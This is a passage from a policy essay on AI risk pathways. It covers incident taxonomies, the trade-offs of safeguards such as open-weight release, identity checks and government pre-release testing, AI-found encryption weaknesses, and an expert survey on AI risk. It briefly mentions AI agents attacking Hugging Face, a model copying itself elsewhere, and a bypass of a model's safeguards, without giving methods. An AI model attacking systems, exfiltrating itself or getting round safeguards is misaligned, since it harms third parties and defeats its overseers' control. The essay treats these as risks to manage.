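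Combining separate estimates for each pathway as if they were independent can greatly understate the risk of a disaster that involves more than one. Suppose a disaster requires both a leaked model and a weakened police force, and each occurs in one year out of ten. If they are independent, both occur in one year out of a hundred. If the same political crisis always causes both, they occur together, and the disaster is possible in one year out of ten.

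### Dimensions and chains of events

Chin would describe each risk along seven dimensions instead of giving it one label:

- Intent: whether anyone meant to cause the harm
- Competency: whether the model succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful
- Entity: whether the harm came from people, AI or both together
- Polarity: whether one agent was involved or several interacted
- Linearity: whether events followed in a simple sequence or through feedback loops
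- Reach: whether the harm stayed with those involved or spread to outsiders
- Order: whether the harm was a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

The entity dimension has three possible values and the other six have two each, which gives 192 possible descriptions. These descriptions capture differences between cases that the four pathways miss, and each value suggests safeguards. For example, if several agents interacted, it helps to map which of them could communicate.

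The descriptions are less precise than they look. Chin applies the seven dimensions to six catastrophic risks, and nine of the 42 entries in the table are "variable". Chin also treats the harm from biological weapons as confined to those involved, although most victims of an epidemic would have nothing to do with the attack. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. Mixed cases also remain difficult to describe using dimensions. In the Grok case, the users intended the harm and the company presumably didn't, so "intent" has no single value. Describing each contribution separately works better.

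Chin's other method is to draw the chain of events from a hazard to its consequences. For Grok, the hazard was a tool that could realistically alter anyone's photo, the event was a request followed by publication, and the consequence was the humiliation of the person pictured. A safeguard can break the chain at any link. If X had checked the request, the finished image and the post, and each check had independently stopped 80 per cent of abuse, 0.8 per cent of the 1.8 million images, or about 14,000, would have got through. If all three checks had used the same classifier and missed the same images, 360,000 would have got through.

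A chain shows where safeguards could go, but each of Chin's diagrams covers only one scenario and gives no probabilities. Chin agrees that concentrating on developers is often the cheapest approach but argues that it is not enough, because many risks are outside developers' control. In campaign advertising, for example, a developer can't make a rival campaign label its videos.

### When one label is enough

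A single label is enough when it would lead everyone to the same next step. If a swindler uses a well-protected model to write scam letters, the bank and the police need only the label "misuse". The attack on Hugging Face had several causes inside OpenAI, but the label "system behaviour" was enough for people to know that they should stop the agents rather than look for a criminal. In an emergency, a rough label within minutes is more useful than a complete analysis a month later, provided that someone corrects the label afterwards.

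Laws and safety plans need the full list of contributions to an incident, because a rule aimed at only one of them may miss the cheapest safeguard. Incident counts need the full list too. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 40 involve only misuse, 30 involve only a company's poor choice of product, and 30 involve both. A database that allows one label per incident, and puts misuse first, will record 70 cases of misuse and 30 of poor product choices, leaving out half of the 60 incidents that involved a poor product choice.

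## How a safeguard for one pathway affects the others

A safeguard that works on one pathway can make harm more likely on another. For instance, identity checks keep some criminals away from a model but give the police a list of its users. The table rates ten safeguards by their effect on each pathway, compared with not having the safeguard.

| Safeguard | System behaviour | Individuals and small groups | States | Company deployment |
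|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Helps: fewer unwanted actions | Neutral: stopping thieves takes refusals | Harmful: officials' orders meet less resistance | Neutral: the product already works as intended |
| Refusal training and classifiers | Neutral: nobody made a harmful request | Helps: blocks obvious requests | Neutral: a state can use another model | Harmful: turns away some honest researchers |
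| Identity checks | Neutral: honest users' agents stray too | Helps: banned users struggle to return | Harmful: creates records to demand | Helps: makes age limits enforceable |
| Guarding the weights | Helps: harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Helps: thieves can't strip out safeguards | Helps: keeps foreign spies out | Neutral: customers get the same product |
| Open-weight release | Harmful: nobody can recall a faulty model | Harmful: no accounts to close | Helps: no government has sole access | Helps: customers depend less on one supplier |
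| Government access before release | Helps: more testers look for faults | Helps: gaps in safeguards come to light | Harmful: early look and a veto | Neutral: the tests are mostly about hacking |
| Secrecy about dangerous findings | Harmful: outsiders can't study the fault | Helps: attackers must find the method themselves | Harmful: officials who know it can use it | Harmful: customers can't judge their exposure |
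| Slower release | Helps: more time for testing | Helps: defenders can repair flaws first | Harmful: rival states may catch up | Helps: schools and employers can adapt |
| Product liability | Helps: makers pay for faults | Helps: makers guard against foreseeable abuse | Neutral: governments are hard to sue | Helps: makers pay for injuries |
| Patching software flaws | Helps: stray agents can't get in | Helps: thieves can't get in | Helps: spies can't get in | Harmful: overloads volunteer maintainers |

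Some of these ratings obscure opposing effects. For example, open-weight release prevents any one government from having sole access to a model, but it also lets any secret police force obtain a copy.

Half of the safeguards increase the risk from states, as the states column shows. Stopping criminals usually requires giving someone the power to monitor users, turn them away or withhold information from them. A government can take over that power or order a company to use it.

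### Open-weight release

People who want developers to publish their weights mostly worry about who controls AI. If a few companies run every good model on their own computers, those companies and their governments decide who may use one. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the supplier goes bankrupt or a minister objects, and can do so without showing patients' details to outsiders. Researchers can study how the model works without asking permission. A coup is also easier to plot when nobody else has a comparable model.

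Opponents worry about who else gets that freedom. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and can't recall it even if it turns out to be faulty. States also benefit, as in the case of the Chinese influence operation that ran open-weight models locally.

Safeguards on a closed model are much less useful against criminals once an open-weight model has the same dangerous abilities. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in September, bans and classifiers on the closed model can keep that ability from criminals for eight months. After that they mostly inconvenience honest people, though defenders may have used the time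 to repair their systems.

The gap also weakens the case for openness, because whoever has the newest closed model stays eight months ahead of everyone else. Very large models need expensive hardware too, since a terabyte of parameters is more than 30 times what most laptops can hold in memory. Open weights therefore spread power to companies, universities and governments more than to ordinary citizens.

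A developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it, but can still publish a harmless one later if it held it back. That is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before release, with its refusals removed, since some users will remove them. It is a weaker reason never to release one, because many models add little to what people can already download.

American law may not allow much more than persuasion. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Whether weights count as speech is also unclear, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. An American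 rule would still leave Chinese developers free to publish, so the United States could lose the benefits of open models without removing the danger.

### Identity checks and the records they leave

In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. With identity checks, Americans could have kept their access, but the government could then have shut foreigners out for months with few American voters noticing. Cutting off everyone presumably increased the pressure to settle the matter.

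Records also outlast the purpose for which a company collected them. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and politics, and a verified name makes those conversations evidence about a particular person. American investigators can demand them with a warrant, and police in a dictatorship may not need one. A company's promise to delete conversations doesn't fully protect users. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order stood for several months. Criminals also want the identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor held for age checks.

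The loss of privacy depends heavily on how many people a company checks. In the earlier example, 100 of the million people who ask about biology mean harm. If the company checks everybody, it collects 10,000 people's documents for each attacker. A classifier flags 95 of the attackers and 9,999 other people. If the company checks only those people, it collects about 106 people's documents for each attacker flagged, but it doesn't check the five attackers whom the classifier misses.

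An outside firm could do the checks, tell the developer only whether each customer passed, and delete the documents. The developer would still need to keep some information to recognise banned customers who return. Such checks seem justified for access to the most dangerous biological and hacking abilities, but not for help with homework.

### Government access before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was meant to provide government testing without requiring developers to get a licence. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners with the government. The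 director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorises compulsory licensing.

The NSA is a sensible choice of tester because, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so the arrangement gives a spy agency an early look at the best hacking tools, though the order calls for limits on how the government uses the models. Government access can also shorten the defenders' head start. If competitors are about seven months behind, as Epoch AI's review suggested for Mythos, 30 days is about a seventh of the lead.

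On 12 June, before the framework was ready, Anthropic received a government export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

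The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers regained access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), which seems inconsistent with a voluntary system.

On 26 June, at the government's request but without a directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The consultancy RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want this to become "the long-term default". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

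An article in Just Security argued that the government could not lawfully require permits without a statute authorizing them, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. That may be true of a formal permit, but export controls already existed, and a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court.

Critics on the left and right describe the result in similar terms. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the system voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author saw involuntary licensing in the order from the start. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials decide before an election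 that only one party is a trusted partner. It offers no evidence that anything similar has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

The government has a fair case. Officials may have known something about the bypass that Anthropic didn't, and a veto that takes months is useless against a flaw that criminals could exploit immediately. Losing two models for nineteen days is a minor loss if it prevents a serious attack.

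The secrecy is harder to defend. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based". The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists open questions, including whether developers may still share models with other governments. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so losing that access would make testing worse. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, without saying which.

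The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. If a restriction lapsed after 30 days unless officials justified it to a judge, the government could still act quickly but would find it harder to use delay as a bargaining tool.

### Secrecy and the weaknesses in encryption

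Much of the encryption that protects bank payments and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Organisations are gradually replacing some of it with "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. If an AI model finds a faster way to solve the problems behind the older encryption, they may have to replace it sooner than planned.

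Anthropic's early findings in this field, published in July as *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), include attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could not be better, because such attacks would either weed out bad candidates or increase confidence in the survivors.

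The next discoveries did affect systems in use. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed them. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

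A day later, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also describes a request to pause, and includes Google, to a lesser extent, among the companies that had alerted the government. He writes that the companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He could not establish whether they all paused. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

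Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not name an algorithm or mention a pause.

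Secrecy protects the public if it delays attackers more than it delays repairs. Suppose a hospital needs two years to replace its encryption. If a company publishes its method, attackers might use it within six months, leaving the hospital exposed for 18 months. If the company keeps the method secret and attackers take three years to rediscover it, the hospital has time to finish, provided someone warns it to start now. Without a warning, it may not start until the attacks do, and would then be exposed for two years. Warning people without revealing the method, as the companies and the government did in December, therefore looks like the best choice. Such a warning can't protect messages that a spy agency has already copied and stored in the hope of reading them later.

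Until the repairs are finished, the people who know the method have an advantage. They work for two companies and the US government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for both protecting American systems and spying on foreign ones. Those two jobs have conflicted before. In 2017 hackers published a tool for exploiting a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for years before telling Microsoft. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable unpatched computers around the world, including many in English hospitals.

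Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

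VandeHei reports the opposite fear among intelligence officials, that China could steal the companies' work. A pause helps with that, since nobody can steal a method that doesn't exist yet. But Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within months, even if not the same ones, which suggests that others with good models will find some too. Goldwasser's position is stronger unless the companies' security is very poor. Her argument also counts against some of the companies' own precautions, because a model that won't help attack encryption won't help independent cryptographers test it.

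Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Fixing flaws in cryptography would take much longer, but a fixed publication date would at least limit how long a few people could keep the advantage. Independent cryptographers could check the findings in confidence until then.

### Whom 272 experts would hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks were worst, who was most exposed and who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

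The study, published in June 2026, covered the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT database. On most questions, experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. If organisations carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic. With practical, cost-effective mitigation, all 24 were still above 5 per cent, and these five were above 10 per cent:

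| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with mitigation | Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | System behaviour; individuals; states |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Individuals; states |
| Environmental harm | 12% | Company deployment |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | Company deployment |
| Centralisation of power | 11% | States; company deployment |

The experts considered users and the general public most vulnerable. They gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated suppliers of computing power and data least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility. Saeri and colleagues compare users and developers to passengers and airlines, but note that aviation has compulsory standards and liability to make the responsible companies careful.

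The experts mostly agreed on who is most exposed and who should act, even though they came from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups. Their agreement counts against any policy that expects users to protect themselves. It doesn't prove that the experts were right, and responsibility is partly a moral question that no survey can answer.

The percentages deserve less trust, partly because the participants were specialists in AI risk and some had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The percentages also combine unlike outcomes, since a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe just as a million deaths did, although the loss is far more likely. The figure for misalignment with mitigation, 9 per cent, is too close to 11 per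 cent to justify different policies.

Adding up the percentages would also be a mistake, because the combined risk depends on whether the individual risks share a cause. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, but if they all had the same cause, the chance could be as low as 10 per cent. The study did not estimate a combined figure.

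The study also can't resolve the conflicts between safeguards. It didn't specify what "mitigation" meant, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few more tests, and the experts weren't asked which measures would work. Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5 all came after the last round ended.

Developers and governments are the best placed to reduce most of these risks, but they are also the most likely to gain from a centralisation of power. Giving them more authority could therefore make that risk worse. Dividing the authority would help. For example, the NSA could test a model's hacking abilities, while a civilian regulator with no use for those abilities decided whether to delay the model's release and published its reasons.
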